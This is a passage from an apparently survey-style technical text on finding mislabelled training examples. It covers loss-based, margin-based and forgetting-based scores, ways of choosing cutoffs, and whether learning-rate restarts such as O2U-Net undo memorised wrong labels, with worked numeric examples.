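Co-teaching drops a fixed share of every mini-batch, even if a batch has no wrong labels. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) instead estimates the probability that each label is correct. It first trains two networks on all the data for a short warm-up (ten epochs for CIFAR-10). At the start of each later epoch, it computes the loss of every training example. If the method is working, a histogram of these losses has two humps, with mostly clean examples in the low-loss hump and mostly mislabelled examples in the high-loss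 one.

They then fit a Gaussian mixture, the sum of two bell curves, to the losses. Each curve has a centre, a width and a share of the examples. The fitting procedure, called expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. It computes how probable it is that each example belongs to each curve, and then adjusts the curves to match those probabilities. Once the curves settle, the probability that an example with loss ℓ is clean is

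w = π₁N₁(ℓ) / (π₁N₁(ℓ) + π₂N₂(ℓ))

where N₁(ℓ) and N₂(ℓ) are the heights of the low-loss and high-loss curves at ℓ, and π₁ and π₂ are their shares.

For example, suppose the low-loss curve has a share of 80%, a centre of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the high-loss curve has a share of 20%, a centre of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. An example with a loss of 0.8 then has an 80% probability of being clean. The probability falls to 42% at a loss of 0.9 and to 10% at a loss of 1.0.

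In most of the experiments, an example keeps its label if w is at least 0.5. Otherwise DivideMix discards the label and trains on the picture with the two networks' average prediction as a substitute. As in Co-teaching, each network uses the division the other produced. DivideMix also mixes each kept label with the network's own prediction. If w is 0.8, the training target is 80% the given label and 20% the prediction.

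The mixture can separate the examples only if the losses form two peaks. In one CIFAR-10 test, 40% of the labels in the affected classes were changed to one similar class, such as deer to horse. The networks fitted many of these wrong labels during the ten-epoch warm-up, and most of the losses ended up close to zero. Li, Socher and Hoi added a penalty for confident predictions during the warm-up, which spread the losses out.

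### The trouble with a single reading

Co-teaching and DivideMix both judge an example by its current loss, so the result depends on when they measure it. The invented losses below are for one clean and one mislabelled example over five epochs.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean example | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Mislabelled example | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 1.61 |

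The gap is largest in epoch 2, at 2.1, and shrinks to 0.6 by epoch 4. In epoch 5 the network has memorised the wrong label and the two losses are equal. The means still differ by a factor of almost four, because they include the epochs before the network memorised the label.

In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which epoch is best, and the best epoch may differ between examples. Small-loss selection delays the problem, since a network can't directly memorise a label it never trains on. But any wrong label that gets through the filter eventually has a low loss too.

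An example's loss also fluctuates from epoch to epoch, partly because the order of the examples changes. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) plotted the margin, a measure related to the loss, for one clean and one mislabelled CIFAR-10 example from a run with 40% label noise. The two curves crossed several times during training, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs.

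### Averaging over the epochs of one run

The most direct remedy is to average the loss over all E epochs:

area under the loss curve = (1/E) × (loss in epoch 1 + … + loss in epoch E)

The area is the sum of the losses rather than their mean, but both rank the examples in the same order. The score takes almost no extra computation, because training computes these losses anyway. Pickler and colleagues list two earlier methods that use it, AUL ("area under the loss") and O2U-Net. O2U-Net also raises and lowers the learning rate during training.

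Averaging reduces the dependence on timing but doesn't remove it. If the run in the table continued for another 45 epochs, with both losses staying at 0.05, the means would fall to 0.09 and 0.21. The mislabelled example would still rank as more suspicious, but the gap between the means would shrink from 1.20 to 0.12. Small random differences in the later losses could then change the order of many examples.

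The area under the margin, or AUM, replaces the loss with a comparison between two classes. The margin in a given epoch is

margin = logit of the assigned class − largest logit of any other class

and AUM is its mean over the epochs. It is positive for an example if, on average, the network prefers the assigned label. A low AUM is suspicious, so the noise score is the AUM with its sign reversed.

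Unlike the loss, the margin shows whether a single other class is competing with the assigned label. Suppose there are ten classes and the network gives the assigned label a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61 however the remaining 0.8 is distributed. If it is spread evenly over the other nine classes, each gets 0.089 and the margin is log(0.2/0.089), or +0.81. The network is unsure, but the assigned label is still its best guess, which suggests a difficult picture. If one other class gets 0.72, the margin is log(0.2/0.72), or −1.28, which suggests a wrong label.

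According to Pleiss and colleagues, a mislabelled image of a bird has a low margin because the updates from the many correctly labelled birds outweigh its own until the network memorises it. They measure AUM only up to the first learning-rate reduction, because the network is more likely to memorise difficult and mislabelled examples after that.

A third option is to average the probabilities instead of the losses. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, call the mean probability of the assigned label its confidence:

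confidence = (1/E) × (probability in epoch 1 + … + probability in epoch E)

They call the standard deviation of the same probabilities the variability. In the five-epoch table, the clean example has a confidence of 0.72 and a variability of 0.24, while the mislabelled one has a confidence of 0.35 and a variability of 0.34.

Confidence is less sensitive than mean loss to a single extreme epoch. Suppose the network gives one label a probability of 0.0001 in the first epoch and 0.9 in each of the next four, and gives another label 0.3 in all five. The first label has the higher mean loss, 1.93 against 1.20, almost entirely because of the first epoch, so mean loss makes it look more suspicious. Confidence makes the second label look more suspicious, because its average probability is 0.30, against 0.72 for the first.

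Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on tasks such as SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. To test whether low confidence indicates wrong labels, they flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, and trained again. The confidence of the flipped examples fell. In a small balanced test, a simple classifier that used only confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly, while one that used only variability did much worse.

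This was an easy test, because the researchers had flipped labels only on examples that the model originally found easy. The check on real mistakes is more informative. The classifier flagged about 15,000 of the 500,000 SNLI training examples, and two of the researchers relabelled a sample of 100 without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. The 76% combines real mistakes with examples that have no clear answer.

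Deleting all low-confidence examples can also remove useful ones. On WinoGrande, a model trained on only the lowest-confidence third of the data reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a random third. Many of the low-confidence examples must therefore have been correctly labelled and informative.

### Counting changes of mind

Averages ignore the order of events, so they can give the same result whether a network learns a label late and keeps it or learns it early and forgets it several times. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network forgets each example. Each time an example appears in a mini-batch, they check whether the network's prediction matches the label. If it matched the previous time and no longer does, they record a forgetting event. An example that the network never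 gets right would have a count of zero, so they rank it as if the network had forgotten it infinitely often.

With the original CIFAR-10 labels, 31.3% of the training examples were "unforgettable" in all five runs, meaning that the network learned them and never forgot them. Toneva and colleagues then randomly changed 20% of the labels. In that experiment, every unforgettable example was correctly labelled, and the most often forgotten examples were mislabelled. Frequent forgetting is less conclusive, because the network also often forgot correctly labelled pictures with unusual features, such as a truck against a brown background.

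Hu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *MILD*, combined forgetting with the time it takes to learn a label. They record for every epoch whether the prediction matches the label and divide the record into unbroken stretches of wrong and right predictions. The noise score is

score = average length of the wrong stretches − average length of the right stretches

The score rises when a label is hard to learn, because the network gets it wrong for many epochs in a row, and when a label is easy to forget, because the network gets it right for only a few epochs at a time. The table compares two invented examples, each of which the network gets right in seven out of ten epochs.

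| Predictions over ten epochs | Forgetting events | MILD score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 7 right | 0 | 3 − 7 = −4 |
| 1 wrong, 4 right, 1 wrong, 3 right, 1 wrong | 2 | 1 − 3.5 = −2.5 |

The second example looks more suspicious, as it should if forgetting is a sign of a wrong label. But Hu and colleagues mostly use a simpler score, the number of wrong epochs minus the number of right ones, which gives both examples 3 − 7 = −4. If the network is right in k of E epochs, this score is E − 2k, so it ranks examples only by how often the network was right. Swayamdipta and colleagues had already used the share of right epochs, which they called "correctness". Hu and colleagues found the two versions of their score very similar in practice, which suggests that the number of right epochs holds most of the useful information.

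MILD trains a model, removes suspicious examples and repeats. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, 95.7% of the examples it kept were clean, compared with 88.4% for small-loss selection in the same procedure. In all these counts, a prediction made with 51% probability has the same weight as one made with 99%, and short runs produce many ties.

### How many examples to flag

All these scores rank examples, but anyone who wants to delete or relabel examples must also choose a cutoff. Someone who assumes a 20% noise rate in a dataset of 1,000 examples will flag 200 of them. If only 100 labels are wrong, even a perfect ranking leads them to flag 100 clean examples. If 300 are wrong, they miss at least 100.

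Co-teaching needs the noise rate from the start, because it determines what fraction of each batch the networks keep in the long run. In their main experiments, Han, Yao and colleagues assumed that they knew the rate, and they suggested estimating it from validation data otherwise. They also tested wrong values on MNIST. With 50% symmetric noise, test accuracy was 91.3% when the networks dropped half of each batch, 75.9% when they dropped a quarter, and 79.4% when they dropped three quarters. The best result, 98.6%, came from dropping 62.5%, somewhat more than the true noise rate. A likely reason is that some wrong labels have fairly low losses, and removing them helps more than discarding some clean examples hurts, at least on a dataset as easy as MNIST.

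It matters when examples are dropped, as well as how many. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning with Noisy Labels*, objected that Co-teaching uses the same kind of schedule for every dataset. Their program searches for a better schedule and can let the keep rate rise again late in training. But it needs a validation set with clean labels to compare schedules, and many people with noisy data don't have one.

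DivideMix chooses the cutoff between clean and mislabelled examples by fitting a mixture of two curves to the losses. The high-loss curve's share of the mixture also gives a rough estimate of the noise rate. MILD fits a mixture of two Weibull curves, which can be lopsided, to its own scores. Both methods depend on the losses or scores forming two distinguishable groups.

Pleiss and colleagues set the threshold for AUM without a clean validation set or an assumption about the shape of the curves. They add a fake class to the dataset and move randomly chosen training examples into it. With N examples and c real classes, they move N/(c + 1) examples, or about 4,090 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the fake class is about as large as the others. All of these labels are wrong, and the network can fit them only by memorising them, so their AUM values show how mislabelled examples behave in that run.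 The threshold is the 99th percentile of these values, and the method flags every other example at or below it. A second run moves different examples into the fake class, so that the method can check the ones moved in the first run.

The method flagged 17.8% of the images in WebVision50, a set of about 100,000 web images labelled with the search terms used to find them. Retraining without the flagged images reduced the test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. On ImageNet, whose labels people had checked more carefully, the method flagged only 2.7% of the images, and removing them made almost no difference.

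The fake class imitates symmetric noise much better than pair noise. Suppose a ten-class dataset has a noise rate of 40%, and the network has learned how common each label is among bird pictures but has not yet memorised any individual picture. The margins for the bird pictures are then as follows.

| Label on a picture of a bird | Margin, symmetric noise | Margin, pair noise |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" | +1.79 | +0.41 |
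| A wrong real class | −2.60 | −0.41 |
| The fake class | −1.79 | −1.79 |

Under symmetric noise, the mislabelled birds have lower margins than the fake class, so the threshold catches them. Under pair noise, the one wrong class is a plausible answer for a bird, so the mislabelled birds have higher margins than the fake class and the threshold misses them. Their margins are still lower than those of the clean birds, so a higher threshold would separate the two groups. In the CIFAR-10 test with 40% pair noise, Pleiss and colleagues' method missed many of the wrong labels. Removing the flagged examples lowered the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, whereas training on the clean examples alone gave 10.8%.

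## 2018–2019: Raising the learning rate to undo memorised labels

Once a network has memorised wrong labels, each further epoch of training makes average loss less useful for finding them. How soon the network memorises them depends partly on the learning rate. In 2018, researchers reported that a high rate can keep a network from memorising wrong labels. In 2019, other researchers raised the rate again after memorisation so that the losses on wrong labels would go back up.

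### A high learning rate holds off memorisation

In *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018) trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise for 120 epochs, once with a learning rate of 0.2 and once with 0.02. Test accuracy stayed high to the end at 0.2, but at 0.02 it was high early on and then fell gradually as the network fitted the wrong labels.

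They trained for 600 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.2 and dividing it by ten after 200 and 400 epochs. While the rate was high, the training loss was higher when more of the labels were random, as one would expect if the network had not memorised them. By the end, the loss was close to zero even when 90% of the labels were random.

The next table comes from a shorter schedule of 120 epochs, in which the learning rate starts at 0.2 and is divided by ten after 40 and 80 epochs. "Best" is the test accuracy at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy.

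| Share of labels randomised | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 87.0% |
| 30% | 88.4% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 85.0% | 55.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 36.6% |
| 90% | 41.1% | 20.4% |

A random label is correct one time in ten, so randomising 50% of the labels gives a noise rate of about 45%. Accuracy began to fall at around epoch 40, when the learning rate first dropped. This fits with how Pleiss and colleagues later chose to stop measuring the margin at the first learning-rate drop.

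Tanaka and colleagues used the effect to correct labels. They kept the learning rate constant and fairly high, and from epoch 70 on they replaced every label with the network's average prediction over the previous ten epochs. They then trained a new network on the corrected labels. With half of the labels randomised, the new network's final test accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 55.3% for ordinary training.

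The best learning rate for this procedure rose with the noise, from 0.01 with no noise to 0.04 with half of the labels randomised and 0.12 with 90% randomised. With 70% randomised, validation accuracy rose from 79.5% at a rate of 0.005 to 85.5% at 0.08, then fell to 83.8% at 0.2.

One of their experiments used mistakes that follow a pattern. They grouped the CIFAR-10 images by similarity, using features from a network trained on ImageNet, and gave each group a single label. This made 37.5% of the labels wrong, yet the training loss was lower than with 30% of the labels randomised. Similar images often shared the same wrong label, so the network could learn many of the mistakes as general patterns, which a high learning rate is unlikely to prevent.

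These experiments show that a high learning rate can delay memorisation. Tanaka and colleagues never raised the rate after lowering it, so they didn't test whether raising it reverses memorisation.

### Restarts on noisy data, for speed

Loshchilov and Hutter had designed their restarts to speed up training. On the original CIFAR labels, they reached comparable or better accuracy in a quarter to half the usual number of epochs. They also noticed that test error under the ordinary schedule began to rise after about epoch 120, a sign of overfitting, while their schedule with restarts overfitted very mildly.

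Li, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Cyclic Annealing Training (CAT) CNNs for Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, applied this kind of schedule to noisy labels. Their method trains a network to predict the true class and also estimates a table of how often each true class receives each label. If 30% of dogs carry the label "cat", the table should contain that figure. The procedure alternates between updating the table with the network fixed and training the network with the table fixed. Training the network to completion every time would take a lot of computation, so they gave each round of training a single short cycle. The total number of epochs is split equally among the cycles, and within each cycle the learning rate falls along the same half cosine wave that Loshchilov and Hutter used.

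They reported that this made the procedure almost C times as fast. They also saved the network at the end of every cycle and averaged the saved networks' predictions, a technique called a snapshot ensemble. Loshchilov and Hutter had found that averaging three snapshots' predictions from one run reduced the CIFAR-10 test error from 4.03% to 3.51%.

Li, Dai and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with 46% pair noise. It classified 99.77% of test images correctly, compared with 99.68% for a simpler method that also estimates such a table, a difference of nine images out of 10,000. They did not use the losses to look for wrong labels, so their results give little evidence of whether the jumps undid any memorisation.

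### How a jump could undo memorisation

A jump in the learning rate could undo memorisation if fitting a wrong label requires very precise weights. Consider a single weight near its best value, and let e be its distance from that value. Close to the minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola:

loss = ½ × L × e²

L is the curvature. If L is large, the valley is narrow and a small error in the weight raises the loss a lot. The gradient is L × e, so one plain gradient step with learning rate r changes the error to

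e − r × L × e = (1 − rL) × e

The error shrinks if the factor 1 − rL lies between −1 and 1, so L must be below 2/r. If L is larger, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. The table lists the factor for a sharp direction and a flat one at two learning rates.

| | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp direction, L = 400 | 0.6 | −3 |
| Flat direction, L = 20 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

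At the low learning rate, the weights settle in both the sharp and the flat direction. After the rate jumps to 0.01, the error in the sharp direction triples at every step, so an error of 0.01 grows to 2.43 in five steps. In the flat direction, the error shrinks to a third of its size over the same five steps. If the network's fit to wrong labels depended on sharp directions and its general patterns on flat ones, the jump would destroy the fit to wrong labels but keep the general patterns.

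In a real network, the error wouldn't keep tripling as it does in this illustration, because the curvature changes as the weights move. The weights may end up in a flatter region where the new rate is stable. The common momentum setting of 0.9 raises the limit on curvature from 2/r to 3.8/r, or 380 at a learning rate of 0.01, so the sharp direction in the table would still be unstable. The most important question is whether memorising wrong labels really depends on sharp directions.

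### Do wrong labels depend on sharp directions?

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, proved a version of the argument for a network with one hidden layer that takes a single number as input and trains with squared error. If the n inputs are evenly spaced and their targets are purely random, then with high probability every solution that fits all the targets exactly has a curvature of at least the order of n². Gradient descent can therefore settle on such a solution only if the learning rate is at most of the order of 1/n², so with ten times as many examples it would have to be a hundred times lower. This makes sense because the inputs get closer together as n grows, and the function must bend more abruptly to reach every target.

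*Taking a Big Step* (2025) gives a similar result for diffusion models, which generate new data by removing noise step by step. A large learning rate destabilises the solution that reproduces the training data.

However, the argument is weaker for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. With two classes, the curvature of this loss with respect to the network's raw output is p(1 − p), where p is the network's predicted probability for the assigned label.

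| Probability of the assigned label | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 |

The more confidently the network fits a label, the flatter the loss becomes. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved that their network can fit any set of labels, even random ones, with arbitrarily small curvature. It can do so with outputs of size γ and a curvature at most proportional to γ × e^(−γ), for large γ and a fixed number of examples. Such solutions need large outputs, and the paper also proves that networks with limited weights cannot overfit in this way. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so it could make a jump in the learning rate more effective. The timing may matter too, since a jump might undo the fit to a wrong label that the network predicts with a probability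 of 0.9 but not one that it predicts with 0.999.

Another difficulty is that training lowers the average loss over many examples, which dilutes the curvature from any one of them. Without momentum, a learning rate of 0.01 is unstable in directions where the curvature exceeds 200. Suppose that one mislabelled picture has a curvature of 400 in a direction that affects no other picture. Averaged over 50,000 examples, that curvature is only 0.008, far too small to cause instability. With mini-batches, the picture counts for more in the one step per epoch that includes it. In a batch of 16, its curvature is divided by 16, so it must exceed 3,200 to make that step unstable. In a batch of 128, it must exceed 25,600.

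Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* that, because of this averaging, a neuron that responds to only a few training examples can have large weights and fit those examples closely while hardly affecting the overall curvature. A neuron can easily be this selective when the inputs have many dimensions. In one of their simulations, gradient descent with a large learning rate produced many such neurons and an error of about 1.105, compared with 0.055 when they penalised large weights. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, so the one-dimensional result of Qiao, Zhang and colleagues may not apply to them.

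Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) reported evidence against the simple picture in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They trained a large image network on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised, estimated the average curvature of the loss over 10,000 images, and removed the flattest components from two of the network's layers.

| | Before removal | After removal |
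|---|---|---|
| Predicts the memorised label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Predicts the true class of those images | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Validation accuracy | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The wrong labels therefore depended mostly on directions that are flat on average. Merullo and colleagues explain that each memorised example can be sharp on its own, but in a different direction from the others, so most of this curvature disappears in the average. General patterns affect many examples in the same direction, so their curvature adds up. If this explanation is right, a jump in the learning rate could disturb the general patterns more than the wrong labels.

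Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. They kept only the directions to which the network's outputs are most sensitive, where sensitivity is closely related to curvature. The result depended on which examples they used to measure sensitivity. With clean examples, the remaining network began to lose the wrong labels it had memorised. With a sample of all the training data, the separation broke down for the network as a whole, although it persisted in some layers. Training steps follow the loss on all the data, so the second measurement is closer to what a jump in the learning rate would act on. That measurement does not clearly place the wrong labels in either sharp or flat directions.

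Changing the learning rate during training gives more direct evidence about the effect of large steps. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to separate automobiles from trucks, using 10,000 examples at a time. They deliberately mislabelled 50 typical pictures. When the largest curvature reached 2/r, where r is the learning rate, they split the run into two copies and halved the rate in one. They compared the copies at points where the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was equal.

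With squared error, the copy with the higher rate fitted both the mislabelled pictures and some artificially altered, correctly labelled ones faster. With cross-entropy, it fitted only the mislabelled pictures faster. This is the opposite of what the simple argument predicts, possibly because, as in the two-class model, examples the network already fits hardly affect the weights any more, while the wrong labels still do. But this experiment differs importantly from a restart, because it changed the rate only by a factor of two, used no mini-batches, and tested whether a high rate speeds up the fitting of wrong labels rather than whether it dislodges labels the network has already memorised.

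In a small example in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026), a memorising network can also be as flat as one that has learned the rule, and plain gradient descent can be stable at the memorising solution.

A jump in the learning rate could still undo memorisation without making any direction unstable. The gradient of a mini-batch differs randomly from the gradient of the whole dataset, and larger steps amplify the effect of these errors. In the flat direction of the parabola example, if the errors have a fixed size, raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.01 makes the weight's typical distance from the minimum about 3.3 times as large. That disturbance might erase a fit to one wrong label, because only one step per epoch restores it, while thousands of examples help to restore a general pattern. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments above don't test it.

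### O2U-Net, step by step

In *O2U-Net* (short for "overfitting to underfitting"), Huang, Qu and colleagues (2019) used the idea to detect wrong labels. They argue that a high learning rate makes a nearly overfitted network jump out of its minimum, but they did not measure curvature. Their procedure has three stages.

1. Pre-training. A network trains on all the data at a constant rate of 0.001, with mini-batches of 128, until its validation accuracy is stable.
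2. Cyclical training. The same network continues with mini-batches of 16, while the learning rate repeatedly falls from about 0.01 to 0.001 and jumps back. The program records the loss of every example in every epoch.
3. Cleaning and retraining. The program removes the k% of examples with the highest average loss. A network of the same design then starts from new random weights and trains on the rest.

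In cyclical training, the rate in epoch t follows a straight line within each cycle. With c epochs per cycle, a highest rate r₁ and a lowest rate r₂,

s(t) = (1 + ((t − 1) mod c))/c

rate(t) = (1 − s(t)) × r₁ + s(t) × r₂

For r₁ = 0.01, r₂ = 0.001 and ten-epoch cycles, s is 0.1 in epoch 1, so the rate starts at 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0091, slightly below r₁. It falls by 0.0009 per epoch to 0.001 in epoch 10, then returns to 0.0091 in epoch 11, so each restart multiplies the rate by 9.1. Huang and colleagues ran cyclical training for at most 200 epochs, enough for 20 cycles of ten epochs or four cycles of fifty.

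To make different epochs comparable, they subtract the average loss of all examples in an epoch from each example's loss in that epoch. The noise score is the average of these differences:

score = average over epochs of (loss of the example − average loss of all examples)

The table shows how this works for four epochs of one cycle. It uses invented losses for a dataset in which 20% of the labels are wrong. The clean examples all have the same loss, and so do the mislabelled ones.

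| Epoch | Learning rate | Clean loss | Mislabelled loss | Average loss | Clean difference | Mislabelled difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0091 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 1.08 | −0.48 | +1.92 |
| 4 | 0.0064 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.64 | −0.34 | +1.36 |
| 7 | 0.0037 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.32 | −0.17 | +0.68 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean | | 0.28 | 1.51 | 0.52 | −0.25 | +0.99 |

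By epoch 10, the network has memorised the wrong labels, and clean and mislabelled examples have equal losses. Without a restart, the losses would probably stay close. If the next restart raises the mislabelled loss to about 3 again, the average loss over many cycles still separates the mislabelled examples from the clean ones.

Subtracting the average does not change the ranking, however. Every example appears once in every epoch, so the subtraction lowers all the scores by the same amount, here 0.52, and the gap between the two means stays at 1.24. O2U-Net therefore ranks examples exactly as the area under the loss curve during cyclical training would. Any advantage over other averages of the loss must come from the cycles and the choice of epochs.

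### What the cycles did to the losses

Huang and colleagues illustrated the effect by training a 101-layer network on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric label noise. After pre-training, they continued training once with a constant learning rate and once with a cyclical one. During the cycles, the losses rose and fell with the learning rate. The mislabelled examples had much higher losses than the clean ones.

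They then ranked the mislabelled examples by average loss. At the constant rate, only the fifth with the highest losses stood out clearly from the clean examples. With cycles, the second and third fifths also stood out much better. The cycles gave higher precision than the constant rate, whatever share of the wrong labels they chose to find.

This comparison is the most direct evidence in *O2U-Net* that cycles help, but it is biased in their favour. The constant-rate average begins only after pre-training, so it leaves out the early epochs, when clean and mislabelled losses usually differ most. A fairer comparison would average the loss over an entire ordinary training run.

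### Detection results

In the main detection test, every method flagged a share of examples equal to the true noise rate. The table gives detection precision on CIFAR-100 with the 101-layer network. CurriculumNet, a comparison method, groups images by how densely they cluster and treats those in sparse regions as difficult. The last column gives the noise rate among the examples left after O2U-Net's removals, calculated from the precision.

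| Noise | Random flagging | Co-teaching | CurriculumNet | O2U-Net | Noise left by O2U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 10% | 10% | 49.6% | 73.0% | 90.8% | 1.0% |
| Symmetric, 20% | 20% | 65.4% | 86.0% | 92.3% | 1.9% |
| Symmetric, 40% | 40% | 78.6% | 76.2% | 92.6% | 4.9% |
| Symmetric, 80% | 80% | 84.7% | 82.3% | 91.7% | 33.2% |
| Pair, 10% | 10% | 44.9% | 62.2% | 64.7% | 3.9% |

O2U-Net's precision is about the same at every level of symmetric noise. But at 80% noise, flagging labels at random already gives 80% precision, so CurriculumNet's 80.0% on CIFAR-10 was no better than chance. At that noise level, a third of the labels that O2U-Net keeps are wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with Co-teaching and CurriculumNet may be unfair, because neither was originally a method for detecting wrong labels.

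Pair noise was much harder, with a precision of 64.7% at a noise rate of 10%, compared with 90.8% for symmetric noise at the same rate. The likely reason, as with the margin, is that the one wrong class is a plausible answer. Before a network memorises individual pictures, it gives that class a probability of about 0.1, so a mislabelled picture has a loss of about 2.3. Under symmetric noise, the network spreads the same probability over 99 classes, and the loss is about 6.9. Many difficult clean pictures could also have a loss of 2.3, but few would have a loss of 6.9.

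Precision under pair noise was 91.6% on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes and more images per class, and 59.2% on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with smaller images. With a nine-layer network, O2U-Net did slightly worse than CurriculumNet under pair noise on CIFAR-100 (60.1% against 63.0%) and Mini-ImageNet (56.6% against 58.4%).

In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, "training with constant learning rate" had a precision of 9.6%, 20.6%, 40.4% and 79.6% at the four levels of symmetric noise, and 10.1% under pair noise, which is what random flagging would give. But their own loss curves for CIFAR-100 show that losses at a constant rate help identify wrong labels. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference, though the detection test may have used the losses from the end of training, when the network had memorised everything. Their detection figures therefore can't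 show how much the cycles add beyond averaging the loss.

All these figures also depend on knowing the noise rate, which Huang and colleagues suggest estimating from a small hand-checked sample. If someone checks 200 pictures and finds 40 wrong labels, the estimate is 20% with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. In a dataset of 50,000 pictures, an error of that size would put the estimated number of wrong labels about 1,400 too high or too low.

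They also tried flagging only the 10% of examples with the highest scores at every noise level. On CIFAR-100 with 20% to 80% symmetric noise, precision was then 96.0% to 96.6%. The highest scores are quite reliable, which helps when only a few labels can be checked.

### Accuracy after retraining

Removing the flagged examples improved the final classifier. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 for the 101-layer network, with ten-epoch cycles for O2U-Net.

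| Noise | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | MentorNet | O2U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 10% | 68.9% | 68.8% | 73.1% | 75.4% |
| Symmetric, 20% | 62.7% | 64.4% | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| Symmetric, 40% | 48.9% | 57.4% | 67.5% | 69.2% |
| Symmetric, 80% | 9.2% | 15.2% | 30.1% | 39.4% |
| Pair, 10% | 69.1% | 70.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |

A method can produce an accurate classifier without detecting mislabelled examples well. With 10% noise, O2U-Net reached almost the same accuracy under pair noise as under symmetric noise, although more than a third of the examples it removed under pair noise were clean. Among 50,000 training pictures, it would remove about 1,770 clean ones and keep as many mislabelled ones. These errors matter mainly to someone who wants a corrected dataset rather than just a good classifier. O2U-Net was also not always the most accurate method. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise,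 MentorNet reached 46.3%, compared with 37.8% for O2U-Net with ten-epoch cycles and 43.4% with fifty-epoch cycles.

Huang and colleagues tested O2U-Net on Clothing1M, a dataset with real labelling mistakes. With the 101-layer network, O2U-Net reached 82.4% accuracy, ahead of CurriculumNet (80.5%), MentorNet (79.3%) and Co-teaching (78.5%). With the nine-layer network, it reached 75.6%, compared with 73.3% for CurriculumNet. They didn't report accuracy for ordinary training on this dataset, so the gain from removing examples is unclear. They also didn't report how many of the removed labels were wrong.

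The Clothing1M figures are also hard to compare with earlier work. Tanaka and colleagues reached 72.2% with a 50-layer network and did not train on the hand-checked labels. Huang and colleagues list 48,000 hand-checked images in their training data, and all the methods they tested with the larger network scored at least 78.5%. The different networks and training data could explain much of the gap between the two papers' scores.

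### Batch size and cycle length

Huang and colleagues varied the batch size in cyclical training with the 101-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 20% symmetric noise. Reducing it from 128 to 16 improved detection slightly, but reducing it further to 4 made detection worse. They attribute the decline to training that was too slow for the network to learn enough within a cycle.

The small gain from reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 is some evidence against a simple form of the curvature argument. For a direction that affects only one picture, steps become unstable at one-eighth the learning rate with the smaller batch, so one might expect the model to stop fitting many more wrong labels. Smaller batches also make training slower, because hardware usually processes large batches more efficiently. With batches of 16, an epoch of 50,000 pictures takes 3,125 steps and 200 epochs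 take 625,000, about eight times as many as with batches of 128, although the total number of pictures processed is the same.

Cycle length had little effect on detection, provided each cycle was long enough for the network to go from underfitting back to overfitting. It affected final accuracy more when there was a lot of noise. On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, the 101-layer network reached 39.4% with ten-epoch cycles and 27.0% with fifty-epoch cycles. On CIFAR-10, the longer cycles were better at the same noise rate. Huang and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Later methods kept the cycles but changed other parts of the training. For example, *Cyclic Learning Rate-Based Co-Training for Image Classification With Noisy Labels* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains two networks at once with cyclic learning rates.

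## 2018–2025: Later tests of restarts and other ways to make a network forget

Besides restarting the learning rate, O2U-Net's cyclical training adds as many as 200 epochs, each of which gives one more loss reading per example, and uses a higher average learning rate than an ordinary run. The rate averages about 0.005 over a ten-epoch cycle, five times the constant rate of 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used for pre-training. More readings or a higher rate might separate clean from mislabelled examples just as well without restarts.

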